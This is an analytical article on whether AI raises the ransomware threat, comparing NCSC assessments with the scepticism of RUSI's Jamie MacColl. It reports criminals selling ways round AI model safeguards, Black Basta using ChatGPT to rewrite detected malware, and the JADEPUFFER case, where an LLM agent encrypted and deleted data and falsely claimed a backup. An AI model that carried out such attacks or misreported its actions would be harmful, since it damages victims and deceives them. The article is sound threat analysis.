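# Jamie MacColl and the NCSC's assessments of how AI changes the cyber threat

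## What the NCSC judged, and what MacColl has said about it

Ransomware is a form of extortion in which criminals lock a victim's computer systems, steal their data, or both, and then demand money to restore the systems or keep the data private. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, advises organisations on cyber defence and assesses how the threat is likely to develop. In January 2024 it published an assessment of how artificial intelligence would affect cyber attacks over the following two years, followed by an update in May 2025. Jamie MacColl, who researches ransomware at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London, has argued over the same period that profit explains the behaviour of ransomware criminals better than technology does.

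An attack starts when criminals gain access to the victim's systems by deceiving an employee, buying a stolen password or exploiting a software flaw that the victim has not fixed. They then spread through the network towards the important systems (lateral movement), copy data out (exfiltration), and often encrypt the machines so that nobody can use them. They then demand a ransom, and usually a negotiation follows. Some victims pay, usually in cryptocurrency.

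One group rarely has to do all of this itself. In the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), MacColl described how criminals split the work in that spring's attacks on British retailers. Scattered Spider, a loose group of mostly young English speakers, reportedly broke in, then deployed the ransomware using off-the-shelf services from Russian criminals. MacColl guessed that a few individuals gained the access and a larger enterprise was behind the ransomware. The committee's chair put the loss to Marks & Spencer alone at £300 million.

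### How the NCSC expresses a forecast

The NCSC says at the start of *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published on 24 January 2024, that its assessment draws on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic material and open sources. Outside readers can check only some of these. MacColl told the Business and Trade Sub-Committee that the NCSC benefits enormously from GCHQ's signals intelligence but depends heavily on large American security vendors for information about actual incidents. Those vendors also sell protection, so their information should be treated with some care, though MacColl did not suggest that it had skewed any NCSC judgement.

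In these documents, words such as "likely" each stand for a fixed range of probability, with gaps between the ranges. The NCSC takes the ranges from a yardstick by the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, the office that leads on standards for intelligence analysts across the British government.

| Term | Probability | Example from the NCSC's AI assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95–100% | AI increases the volume and impact of cyber attacks within two years |
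| Highly likely | 80–90% | Only attackers with good data, expertise and resources manage the more sophisticated uses |
| Likely | 55–75% | Better access through AI adds to the global ransomware threat |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Highly capable states hold enough malware to train an AI model on it |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Attackers achieve the more advanced uses before 2025 |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | None |
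| Remote chance | 0–5% | Everyone has access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 |

The last example comes from the May 2025 update and the others from January 2024. The yardstick covers only how probable an event is, not how good the evidence for that probability is. The NCSC gave no public rating of that evidence in either document.

### The January 2024 assessment

The NCSC expected the almost certain increase to come from attackers improving their existing methods. States and criminals of every skill level were already using AI to some degree. The NCSC expected the clearest gains in reconnaissance (researching a target to find ways in) and social engineering (manipulating people into giving up information or access). A language model can write a phishing email without the spelling and translation mistakes that used to give such emails away. Later in an attack, AI would help criminals identify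 data worth stealing and analyse it faster once they had it.

The NCSC expected AI to help much less with the stages in between. Writing malware, finding software flaws and moving through a network would still need human experts. A model might generate malware that evades security filters, but only if it was trained on good exploit data, which few attackers had. The NCSC also saw data as the main bottleneck for reconnaissance and social engineering at scale, but expected this bottleneck to ease as each successful theft gave attackers more data to train on.

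The NCSC stated that these judgements assumed no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI" during the period. Its glossary defines the term loosely, as an advanced system with a transformative impact on society, and gives artificial general intelligence as an example. The analysts wrote that a breakthrough could have significant implications for malware and for zero-day exploits, which attack flaws that have no fix yet. They also wrote that defenders would use AI too and offset some of the threat, but conceded that nobody yet understood by how much.

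The assessment's central table sorts attackers into three classes and rates the uplift, or gain in capability, that AI would give each class at each stage. The ratings, from lowest to highest, are "minimal uplift", "moderate uplift", "uplift" and "significant uplift". It is easy to miss that "uplift" alone ranks above "moderate uplift".

| Stage | Highly capable states | Other capable states, firms selling to states, organised crime | Novice criminals, hackers-for-hire, hacktivists |
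|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Social engineering, including phishing and password theft | Uplift | Uplift | Significant (from low base) |
| Tools such as malware and exploits | Uplift a realistic possibility | Minimal | Moderate (from low base) |
| Lateral movement | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Exfiltration | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

In the row on social engineering, an organised crime group gets "uplift". It probably already has people who can write a passable email in English, and AI lets them write more and better emails, faster. A novice gets "significant uplift" because the novice's emails were bad to begin with. The words "from low base" matter because the ratings measure change, and a novice who improves a great deal may still end up well behind a professional who improves somewhat.

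Established ransomware groups mostly belong in the middle column. According to that column, AI helps these groups find and deceive victims and steal their data, but does almost nothing to improve their malware or their movement inside a network.

In the row on tools, novices get moderate uplift and organised crime gets only minimal uplift. This is hard to reconcile with the accompanying text, where the NCSC judged it highly likely that any limited uplift in malware and exploit development would go only to attackers who were already capable. The most likely explanation is that novices could buy tools they couldn't build themselves, since the NCSC was almost certain that capable groups would sell AI-enabled tools to anyone willing to pay.

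### "Almost certain" and "likely"

The assessment's judgement about ransomware is weaker than its judgement about cyber attacks in general. The NCSC reasoned that AI improves phishing, which provides much of the access ransomware criminals need, so criminals' use of AI to improve access is *likely* to contribute to the global ransomware threat. On the yardstick, that leaves a chance of between 25% and 45% that it would not, compared with at most 5% for the general claim about volume and impact. The NCSC did not say how large the contribution would be, so even a small one would make the judgement correct.

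News coverage dropped the distinction. The cyber security news site The Record reported in *British intelligence warns AI will cause surge in ransomware volume and impact* that the NCSC was "almost certain" that ransomware attacks would increase in both volume and impact, and called this the highest confidence rating that British analysts use. Digital Watch's *UK NCSC* also treated ransomware as part of the general increase.

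The journalists had some excuse, because the NCSC's own press release had done the same thing. It said that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks, "including ransomware", and later that better access "will contribute" to the ransomware threat, without "likely". The NCSC did something similar in May 2025, when its update described "a risk" that AI developers would put quick releases ahead of security, but its press release said they would "almost certainly" do so.

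The two officials whom the NCSC quoted in January 2024 also differed in emphasis. Lindy Cameron, then its chief executive, called the use of AI in cyber attacks "evolutionary not revolutionary" and said it enhanced threats such as ransomware without transforming the risks in the near term. James Babbage, a director general at the National Crime Agency (NCA), which leads the British police response to organised crime, said the ransomware threat was "likely to increase". He was less cautious about newcomers, saying without qualification that AI makes cybercrime easier to take up, which adds to the number of criminals, and that it will make them more capable. The assessment also says that AI makes cybercrime easier to take up, but does not forecast that the number of criminals would grow.

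These judgements are also hard to check afterwards. The NCSC wrote that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of cyber operations would indicate that attackers had harnessed AI effectively, but this is a poor test because attacks can increase for many reasons. The Record cited figures from the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, showing 874 ransomware attacks on British organisations in the first three quarters of 2023, against 739 in the whole of 2022. Ransomware was therefore already rising quickly while criminal use of AI was, in Cameron's word, "emergent", so a continued rise would not by itself be strong evidence that attackers were using AI effectively.

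### The May 2025 update and what followed

The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* kept the core of the earlier view. The NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly keep making parts of an intrusion more effective and efficient, which would make attacks more frequent and intense. The gains would still come from improving existing methods, and only highly capable states would be able to make full use of AI in advanced operations. Novices would again gain "from a low base".

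The emphasis moved from attacks that deceive people to attacks that exploit software. The NCSC now thought it highly likely that the most significant development would be AI-assisted research into software vulnerabilities and ways to exploit them. It judged that attackers would almost certainly get better at exploiting known vulnerabilities, which already have a fix that many users have not installed. It also foresaw a "digital divide" between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled attackers and a large number that do not. Fully automated attacks, and organisations' own AI systems as a new way in for attackers, got more attention than in 2024, when the NCSC had barely touched on them. Training data mattered less than before, because the NCSC expected most groups to use or adapt commercial and open-source models.

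The update drops the uplift table and replaces the assumption about transformative AI with a short warning that "technical surprise is likely". It mentions cyber criminals but never uses the word "ransomware", and it neither renews nor withdraws the January 2024 judgement that AI would likely add to the ransomware threat.

The NCSC gave a much stronger warning about ransomware in November 2026, when its chief said that AI-powered malware is highly likely to feature in ransomware attacks on British critical infrastructure by 2028 (Poireault, 2026, *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*). The 2024 table had listed malware among the areas where organised crime stood to gain least. The two forecasts cover different periods, so they do not contradict each other, but the NCSC's expectations have clearly shifted. A third NCSC assessment, *Artificial intelligence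 and cyber intrusion*, also makes projections to 2028. In December 2026, the NCSC published a blog post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which is much stronger language than "evolutionary not revolutionary".

In its annual review for 2026, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC still considered AI unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally, but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

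### MacColl's record

MacColl was a professional musician with the band Bombay Bicycle Club and studied war and international relations. According to RUSI's *Jamie MacColl*, an older staff profile, he then analysed cyber threats at a private company, Orpheus Cyber, before joining the institute. He is now a Senior Research Fellow there and, according to RUSI's *Ransomware in our age of Disorder with Jamie MacColl*, represents it at the Counter Ransomware Initiative, which has more than 80 member countries. The NCSC funded a large project of his on the harm that ransomware does to British organisations.

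Much of MacColl's influence has come through Parliament. He gave evidence to the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy in spring 2023, and RUSI says its researchers played a large part in the committee's ransomware report that December. In a RUSI commentary the same month, about six weeks before the NCSC's first assessment, he forecast that ransomware would probably dominate cybercrime for the next ten years unless something changed the criminals' costs and benefits. The NCA reasoned similarly in the NCSC's January 2024 press release, saying that no other kind of cybercrime was likely to replace ransomware that year because ransomware was lucrative and had an established business model.

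MacColl returned to the same committee in March 2025 and told members that the core ransomware business model had not changed since 2021 and had not needed to, because it was still profitable (Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, *Oral evidence*, 2025). He said police operations and quarrels among criminals had broken up the big ransomware enterprises, so the criminal market was more fragmented and had more lone operators who might attack a hospital or a school. Nobody on the panel, including MacColl, brought up AI.

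MacColl also objects when he thinks officials exaggerate. In November 2024 a British minister claimed that Russia could "turn the lights off for millions" with cyber attacks. MacColl responded in RUSI's *UK minister criticized over ‘hyperbolic’ speech on Russia’s cyber capabilities* (2024) that the suggestion "is not grounded in reality" and that such language helps Russia, because Russian intelligence wants to create panic. The dispute was not about AI or extortion, but it shows the standard he holds official warnings to.

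MacColl has made no known public comment on either of the NCSC's AI assessments, so whether he thinks they meet that standard is unknown. He came closest in July 2025, two months after the update, when the Business and Trade Sub-Committee asked him what he would add to the other witnesses' account of the threat. He said "we can get quite caught up in thinking about AI-enabled cyber-crime", but that many criminal tactics had not changed for four or five years. He attributed this to the money criminals could still make and to a response too weak to force a change. Minutes later he praised the NCSC for "being measured about potential cyber-threats", but his example was its handling of the Chinese firm Huawei's role in 5G networks in 2019, and he did not connect the praise to AI.

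MacColl's other remarks are less relevant to the NCSC's assessments. On *Ransomware Nation*, an autumn 2025 episode of the podcast The Security Circle, he complained that he could hardly get funding for core cyber security research because "the only thing people care about is AI", and predicted that the bubble would burst to some extent. His complaint was about research funding and doesn't show what he thinks attackers can do with AI. On Bluesky, between late April and October 2025, MacColl (2025) posted and shared items about ransomware but nothing about the update of 7 May. In RUSI's 2026 paper *Rebooting the UK's Cyber Strategy*, he and his colleague Joseph Jarnecki recommended an organisational change, a joint assessments unit across government, as part of a better balance between work on hostile states and work on cybercrime. Jarnecki, not MacColl, told the BBC that AI could help hackers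 imitate bureaucratic language, a remark that RUSI carries on its website.

MacColl's fullest statement on AI is *Beyond the Hype*, an August 2026 RUSI commentary he wrote with Will Lyne, who was at the NCA in 2025. It targets the claims of cyber security marketers and does not name the NCSC. Any apparent disagreement between MacColl and the NCSC therefore comes from comparing their texts, and he may not have intended it.

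## Does easier access mean more ransomware?

The NCSC reached its January 2024 forecast that AI would increase ransomware in four steps. First, AI makes reconnaissance and phishing more effective, which the NCSC considered almost certain. Second, novices gain the most from this. Third, criminals therefore break into more devices and accounts, though the NCSC gave no probability for this step. Fourth, some of those break-ins end in extortion, so ransomware grows, which the NCSC rated only "likely".

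Besides phishing, attackers could enter this chain through software flaws. When a software company releases a security fix, it also alerts attackers to the flaw, and anyone who hasn't installed the fix is exposed. The NCSC wrote in 2024 that attackers were already exploiting such flaws sooner after each fix, and that AI was highly likely to help them find unpatched machines faster. By May 2025, when the NCSC focused its update on software flaws, the gap between disclosure and exploitation had shrunk to days. The NCSC also thought AI was highly likely to help the most skilled attackers find and exploit zero-days.

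In the same update, the NCSC linked novices less closely to ransomware. It now expected AI tools to help them with opportunistic information gathering and disruption, but did not mention help with gaining access to systems for extortion.

Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, took the argument about software flaws further in a lecture at RUSI in June 2026. He presented a new judgement that attackers were "highly likely" to use AI by 2028 to exploit known weaknesses in ageing technology across critical infrastructure, according to The Record's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure, cyber chief* (2026). RUSI's own summary, *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026), uses "likely", which is one step lower on the yardstick. The Record put "highly likely" in quotation marks, so the phrase is probably the NCSC's.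 Horne also said that the NCSC had handled more than 200 incidents affecting infrastructure in the year to May and believed states were behind about 75% of them. The warning is therefore mainly about hostile states, and it applies to ransomware only if criminals use similar tools against the same old equipment.

### Are criminals short of victims?

Lyne and MacColl reject the last step of the NCSC's reasoning, that easier access means more ransomware. In their RUSI commentary they describe the supply of potential victims as "effectively unlimited", because so many organisations are poorly defended, and conclude that access does not limit the current ransomware business. A group that already has more ways in than it can use gains little from another one. They do accept the NCSC's starting point, that AI makes some steps of an attack, including phishing, more productive. Their premise is also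 close to the NCSC's statement in its January 2024 press release that most ransomware incidents come from poor basic security rather than sophisticated techniques.

One of their two pieces of evidence is a leak from Black Basta, a ransomware group that apparently worked from offices in Moscow. In February 2025 someone published over 200,000 of its internal messages, dating from September 2023 to September 2024. The security company Trellix examined them in its *Analysis of Black Basta Ransomware Chat Leaks*. Members used ChatGPT to write formal letters in English, paraphrase text, debug code and collect contact details for staff at target companies. One member accidentally logged in to a computer that an employee was using, and had ChatGPT write a message passing the intrusion off as a routine check. The group's leader told a programmer to use ChatGPT to rewrite malware that security software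 had begun to detect.

Lyne and MacColl compare the group's use of the tool to what a software developer or project manager might do with it. The comparison is fair for most of the examples, though rewriting malware to avoid detection is a little less mundane than they make it sound. The bigger problem is that the messages stop in September 2024. They show how one established group used early models, but are weak evidence of what such a group would do with the models of late 2026.

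The chats also contain some evidence that access is a constraint. Black Basta spent a lot of time and money on loaders, the programs that bring further malware onto a victim's machine. Its leader said the group had needed a year to develop a new one after the takedown of Qakbot, which it had used before. It apparently rented another for about $4,000 a month, and the developer of a third wanted $1 million for a year's exclusive use. Vulnerable organisations may be plentiful, but breaking into them still takes time and money, and AI could reduce both.

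Whether the cost matters depends on the profit from each attack. Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to extortion, set out a simple model in *Ransom Monetization Rates Fall to Record Low Despite Jump In Average Ransom* (2023). Expected income from an attack is the probability that the victim pays multiplied by the likely payment. Expected profit is that income minus the cost of getting in and of the skilled work that follows. An attacker who spends $500,000 on a zero-day and then four weeks exploring a network by hand needs a very large ransom to make a profit. A small dental practice may be likely to pay, but it couldn't afford a ransom that large.

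If AI makes access cheaper, attacking some small victims becomes worth the effort. Criminals seem to respond to changes in profit like this. When ransoms became harder to collect in early 2023, attacks by Dharma and Phobos, two kinds of ransomware long used by busy groups, fell by roughly 37% compared with a year earlier, and Coveware saw far fewer encryption attacks on small businesses. Cheaper access could increase such attacks. The effect would be modest if access is a small part of the total cost, which is probably true of the big encryption attacks that need skilled people for weeks.

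### Cl0p and its thousand victims

Lyne and MacColl also cite as support the Cl0p group's attack on MOVEit, a program that organisations use to transfer files. In May 2023, Cl0p used a zero-day in MOVEit to steal data relating to over a thousand victims. Lyne and MacColl say there were "indications" that the group had trouble managing so many victims.

Those indications go back to the weeks after the attack. In Computer Weekly's *One month after MOVEit*, Charles Carmakal of the security firm Mandiant described Cl0p as a small team that had overwhelmed itself with stolen data and was making mistakes. Unusually, Cl0p had asked its victims to get in touch instead of contacting them, which may have been a way to save work. Christopher Budd of Sophos, another security firm, compared the group to a helpdesk swamped over the holidays. Close to 300 victims were publicly known at the time. Both men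 inferred the overload from how Cl0p behaved, but the inference is reasonable.

Cl0p still made a lot of money despite the overload. Coveware estimated that it might earn $75–100 million from the campaign, nearly all of it from a handful of victims who paid very large ransoms. Well over 90% of victims never negotiated. Coveware's chief executive, Bill Siegel, explained in SC Media's *Cl0p to rake in up to 100m in MOVEit hack amid record* that the MOVEit campaign had at least ten times as many direct victims as Cl0p's earlier campaigns against similar products, so the group could concentrate on the largest ones and those most likely to consider paying.

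Suppose a group can handle 50 negotiations. With 100 victims, it has to take half of them, including some poor prospects. With 1,000, it can take the most promising 5% and earn more from the same number of negotiations. Extra access can therefore be worth having even for a group that can't process it all.

Another problem with using MOVEit to argue that new flaws won't much change the number of victims is that one flaw led to the theft of data from over a thousand organisations. They were victims whether or not Cl0p found time to negotiate with them. The case is decent evidence that the size of a group's staff limits how many extortions it can run at once, but much weaker evidence that more access leaves the harm or the profit unchanged.

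### Newcomers

Cl0p's limit applied to one small team. If AI brought in ten more teams, each would have its own negotiators and victims. Lyne and MacColl's argument is most convincing for established groups, which have the contacts and money to obtain access in several ways. A newcomer may have neither, and the NCSC expected novices to gain the most from AI.

To extort a victim, a novice who has gained access still has to move through the network, and the NCSC's 2024 table showed AI giving novices no help with that. Novices can rent some of what they lack. ISACA's *AI driven ransomware fuels rise in new cyberthreat groups* attributes part of the recent growth in new groups to "white label" services such as DragonForce's RansomBay, which let people with the intent but no infrastructure run extortion under their own brand. Despite the article's title, this explanation is about the criminal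 market rather than AI. The two could reinforce each other, since AI that helps a novice get into a network is more useful if the novice can rent the means to extort the victim. Nobody has yet shown that this combination accounts for a large share of the new groups.

### Claude Mythos and the flood of flaws

AI models that find software flaws are a harder test of the access argument. Anthropic's Claude Mythos attracted particular attention in 2026. Aybars Tuncdogan, a guest author for RUSI, reports in *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* that a preview version helped identify 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. Nobody disclosed how serious they were. An earlier Claude Opus model had found 22, 14 of them high-severity. Exploits for unknown browser flaws can sell for a few hundred thousand to several million dollars, so automating even part of the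 work could make these scarce exploits much cheaper. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos also carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks.

Lyne and MacColl mention Mythos when they discuss fears of a "vulnpocalypse", in which newly found flaws overwhelm defenders and give criminals access to many victims. They think a significant shift in ransomware victims is unlikely because, as they argue throughout, criminals already have enough access to run a profitable business. On this view, new flaws mostly add to a supply that criminals weren't using up.

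Horne puts more weight on the harm. In a piece summarised in Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats*, he wrote that the newest models will make flaws easier, faster and cheaper to find and exploit. He added that the longer-term effect could be positive if technology suppliers use the same tools. Tuncdogan expects something similar, with the main danger coming before defenders adapt. He compares this to the 2000s, when hacking tools such as Metasploit became widely available and serious defenders adopted them too.

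By November 2026, the number of software flaws being discovered had risen sharply. Horne said that major suppliers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). He warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. However, experts had not observed a rise in exploitation to match the rise in discovered flaws.

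This is what we would expect if Lyne and MacColl are right, but a delayed rise would look the same early on, and Horne was talking about all cyber incidents, not only ransomware. A few months of quiet can't settle whether access is the constraint. The case that it isn't will look considerably stronger if exploitation stays flat well into 2027 while suppliers keep fixing flaws at this rate and attackers have comparable models.

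Even an accurate count of new flaws would not fully address Lyne and MacColl's point that criminals have plenty of victims. Their argument is incomplete, though, because this could be true while the most lucrative organisations remain hard to enter. Cheap zero-days might therefore change who gets attacked more than how many. That would matter a great deal to a well-defended hospital network or food distributor, even if the total number of victims barely changed.

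### What the figures can attribute to AI

The NCSC's incident counts don't show a steady rise. In the year to August 2025 it received 1,727 reports and helped with 429 incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025). It classed 204 of these as nationally significant, up from 89 the year before. For the following year, *UK warns AI-powered ransomware will likely target critical infrastructure by 2028*, on the blog The IT Nerd (2026), gives 1,831 reports (up 6%), 337 incidents that needed the NCSC's help and 80 of national significance (down 61%).

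That last figure needs some caution. In April 2026 Horne said the NCSC was still handling about four nationally significant incidents a week, according to a Reuters story carried by Daily Maverick (2026). At that rate the total would reach 80 in about 20 weeks. Horne may have been using the previous year's average, which was almost exactly four, the NCSC may have changed how it classifies incidents, or the blog could be wrong.

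If the fall is real, it is some evidence against a forecast of more frequent and more intense attacks, but little can be inferred from it about ransomware. Horne attributed most of the nationally significant incidents to hostile governments, though he described ransomware as the most common risk for organisations. The counts also leave out victims who never tell the NCSC.

Payments are a better measure of whether ransomware is growing as a business, but changes in them are no easier to attribute to AI. Criminals extorted at least $1 billion in 2023, then a record, according to cryptocurrency analysis cited by Assured (2024). In the second quarter of that year, the share of victims who paid fell to a record low of 34% in Coveware's cases. The average payment rose by 126% in three months to $740,144, while the median rose by only 20%, largely because Cl0p and similar groups demanded more from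 very large companies. Total income can rise while a smaller share of victims pay, and one successful campaign can distort a global average. A rise or fall in payments after 2024 would reflect police operations, better backups and victims' willingness to pay, as well as any effect of AI.

Data on how attackers got in has a different weakness, because attackers can use AI without changing their methods of entry. Jarnecki and MacColl wrote in RUSI's *A Crossroads for UK Cyber Strategy* in 2025 that ransomware attacks still relied largely on the tactics of 2019 and 2020: flaws or bad settings in internet-facing devices, stolen passwords, and phishing. According to The IT Nerd, the NCSC said much the same in its 2026 annual review but added that AI was making these techniques more efficient.

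Both statements are as consistent with the NCSC's forecast as with MacColl's scepticism. An investigator who finds that an attack began with a phishing email records it as phishing, whether a person or a model wrote the email. The NCSC expected AI to improve old methods, so their continued use isn't evidence against its forecast. A proper test would compare the cost and success rate of break-ins by criminals who use AI with those by criminals who don't. Leaked chats are the closest thing to such evidence, but they are rare and surface late.

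### Good advice that organisations can ignore

MacColl attributes the supply of easy victims partly to British policy. "The NCSC puts out extremely good guidance", he told The Observer, as reproduced in RUSI's *Pro-Russia hackers declare war on Britain*. "The problem is it’s voluntary and it’s not being followed." He also thought Britain had fallen behind the EU on regulation. In December 2024, Horne had also said in the NCSC's *Risk facing UK widely underestimated cyber chief to warn in first major* that organisations needed to follow the agency's advice much more.

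In their February 2026 RUSI paper, MacColl and Jarnecki cite a government-commissioned estimate that malicious cyber incidents cost British businesses £14.7 billion a year, and a reported loss of £1.9 billion from the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover. Successive governments had relied on voluntary standards, regulated only critical infrastructure and tried to avoid costs for business, and they think this approach failed to reduce the harm meaningfully. They recommend making boards legally accountable for cyber risk, requiring companies to report those risks openly, and charging regulated firms an annual fee to fund enforcement. In a PoliticsHome article, they also proposed shifting the cost of insecure technology from citizens and small businesses to large vendors and corporations.

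The "digital divide" in the NCSC's May 2025 update covers much the same weak organisations, but the NCSC attributed it to unequal access to AI for cyber defence. Jarnecki and MacColl see the divide as older than AI. Too few organisations have a commercial or legal reason to meet even minimum standards, and technology vendors rarely profit from making products secure. Access to a better AI tool is unlikely to protect a firm that leaves a free security fix uninstalled for months.

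The NCSC has since moved towards this account. According to Martin, the NCSC wrote in its 2026 annual report that AI "did not create these cybersecurity weaknesses" and blamed years of neglected maintenance and missing basic protections. The large number of fixes also widens the divide, because each one protects those who install it and helps attackers target those who don't.

Policy has moved more slowly. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require operators of essential services to make improvements, had only reached report stage in the House of Commons by May 2026, according to Parliament's research office, POST. That autumn the government announced plans to consult on making technology companies liable for breaches caused by insecure products, close to what Jarnecki and MacColl had asked for.

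If such measures work, they will also weaken the argument that access doesn't matter. Lyne and MacColl's claim that the supply of victims is effectively unlimited depends on defences being as poor as they are now. Better defences would leave fewer easy victims, so an AI model that finds new ways in would be more useful to a ransomware group than it is today.

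## Will criminals automate their attacks?

AI could also do much of the work that follows a break-in. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose each action based on the results of earlier ones. The NCSC's January 2024 assessment barely mentioned such agents, though it said the more advanced uses of AI were unlikely before 2025 and out of reach for most attackers.

In its May 2025 update, the NCSC judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely" before 2027 and said skilled people would have to stay involved. On the yardstick, "unlikely" means roughly a one in three chance. The NCSC was almost certain that skilled attackers would keep trying to automate parts of an attack, such as finding flaws or altering malware to avoid detection. The update does not define "advanced", which makes the forecast harder to score.

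The NCSC also rated it highly likely that by 2027 skilled criminals would get around the safeguards on AI models and commercial security-testing tools, and sell the results "as a service" to people who couldn't do this themselves. Part of this had happened by August 2026, according to *JADEPUFFER and the Arrival of Agentic Ransomware Threats*, an analysis by ZeroFox, a company that monitors criminal forums. Sellers were offering stolen access to commercial models, as well as chatbots without safeguards at prices from about $50 a month to $220 for lifetime access. These chatbots write phishing messages and malicious code on request, but they don't carry an attack from one stage to the next. ZeroFox had found nobody selling a packaged agent that does. It thinks the people who can build one are keeping it for themselves, but it concedes that its monitoring is poor at spotting private tools.

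### Why criminals change their methods

Lyne and MacColl think most ransomware criminals have little reason to want such an agent. In their RUSI commentary, they argue that criminals innovate when doing so raises profits or restores profits cut by, for example, better security. Otherwise criminals stick with what works, because a new method takes time and might fail. Lyne and MacColl compare the typical group to a badly run tech startup, and think most criminals copy others.

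Lyne and MacColl use the history of ransomware as evidence. Early attempts at extortion by computer made little money. The business grew rapidly in the late 2010s, using many techniques that banking malware had relied on for nearly a decade. They attribute this growth to six changes, most of them in how criminals organised themselves.

The first was a move from targeting individuals to targeting organisations, which could afford larger ransoms. Criminals also began to run attacks by hand, which let them choose what data to steal and set the opening demand to suit the victim. They specialised, so someone good at one part of the job could sell that service to others. Some groups organised themselves like ordinary businesses, which helped them grow. Cryptocurrency gave them a cheap and reliable way to collect large payments. Finally, groups built brands, partly to frighten victims and partly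 to persuade them that a gang would keep its word once they had paid.

This history supports the claim that organisation mattered more than better malware. It gives weaker support to the claim that new technology rarely opens opportunities for criminals, because cryptocurrency was a new technology that did open them. The fact that criminals didn't invent cryptocurrency doesn't distinguish it from language models, which they didn't invent either.

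Specialisation also fits the NCSC's forecast quite well. If one skilled group builds a reliable agent and rents it out, other criminals can use it without innovating themselves, just as they already buy access and malware. ZeroFox notes how quickly a profitable idea can spread. The Maze group pioneered double extortion, which combines encryption with a threat to publish stolen data, in late 2019. By the end of 2020, criminals had adopted it for at least 15 kinds of ransomware.

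### When would automation pay?

Lyne and MacColl conclude that criminals are unlikely to use AI agents widely unless existing methods become significantly less profitable. This implies that successful policy could push criminals towards AI, because existing methods earn less when companies defend themselves better or refuse to pay. MacColl has spent years recommending measures that would make those methods less profitable.

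There are some signs that returns are under pressure. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,158 IT and security leaders whose organisations had suffered an attack in the past year, found that median demands and median payments had both fallen. But the median payment could also fall because criminals attacked smaller victims, so a lower median does not necessarily mean lower profits.

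Profits may also not need to fall before criminals automate. In an invented example, an attack brings in $50,000 on average and costs $30,000 in skilled labour, for a profit of $20,000. An agent that does half the labour saves $15,000 and raises the profit to $35,000. If ransoms then fall by a fifth, the profit is $10,000 without the agent and $25,000 with it. The agent saves $15,000 in both cases, so a criminal who simply wants the most money should adopt it whether or not ransoms fall.

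Lyne and MacColl's conclusion therefore depends on criminals being cautious or lazy as well as greedy. That is plausible for people who already earn well, though falling profits would make them less complacent. It also makes adoption depend on how hard agents are to set up, and setting them up is getting easier. Lyne and MacColl say nobody should dismiss the possibility that AI could remove the organisational limits on ransomware groups, but they found limited evidence of it in August 2026.

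### JADEPUFFER

The best-known test case is JADEPUFFER, the name the cloud security company Sysdig gave to an attacker it described in July 2026. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, called the attack the first documented case of ransomware run entirely by a language model. The agent got in through a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, for which a fix had been available for more than a year. It then moved to a separate database server, encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted data and left a ransom note.

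Lyne and MacColl don't accept that the attack was fully automated. They write that a human still chose the targets, built the infrastructure and oversaw the attack at every stage.

Clark largely settled the first two points within a week. In an interview with the news site CyberScoop, which Сизов (2026), in *Перша автономна атака ШІ програми-вимагача потребувала контролю людини*, summarises, he explained that a human had set up and directed the operation. Clark's report had called the origin of the database password unknown. He now said that someone had obtained it in an earlier break-in and supplied it to the operation. Together, the report and the interview give this division of work:

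| Task | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the victim | A human |
| Providing the servers used to run the attack | A human |
| Obtaining the database password | A human, before the attack |
| Searching the first server for passwords and other secrets | The agent |
| Diagnosing and correcting failed steps | The agent |
| Encrypting and deleting data, writing the ransom note | The agent |
| Supplying the Bitcoin address for payment | Unclear |

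The third point, about oversight at every stage, goes further than the evidence. Clark counted more than 600 separate pieces of code, many with plain-English comments explaining why the agent was taking each step. After one failed login, the agent worked out the cause and sent a corrected 15-line program within 31 seconds. A person could hardly have done that by hand. Sysdig couldn't see the agent's instructions or settings, so someone may have been watching, but nothing in Clark's report shows a human steering the attack once it was under way. Lyne and MacColl therefore understate how automated JADEPUFFER was, even though "end-to-end" is too strong a description.

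The extortion was badly executed. The agent generated a random encryption key, displayed it once and never saved it, so the victim couldn't have recovered the records even by paying. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note also appears as an example in Bitcoin's documentation. Either the operator controlled that address, or the model had reproduced it from its training data and any ransom would have gone to a stranger. The agent wrote that it had backed up the data before deleting it, but Clark found no evidence of this.

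The operator learned quickly, though. Sysdig's *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026), published later in July, describes a second attack through the same Langflow server, with the same contact address. This time the operator had purpose-built ransomware aimed at the files of trained AI models, and a sounder way of handling keys. When the agent couldn't deliver the ransomware as planned, it took under six minutes to build another route, fixing its own errors as it went. Clark estimates that replacing one production model costs $75,000 to $500,000. Sysdig sells protection for this kind of system, so the estimate may be high.

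JADEPUFFER doesn't refute the NCSC's forecast. Humans did essential work, and it's hard to call the attack advanced when Clark himself wrote that none of the techniques were novel or sophisticated. But the attack does make the NCSC's 2024 table look dated. The table listed little or no uplift for criminals in moving between systems, and here an agent did much of that work.

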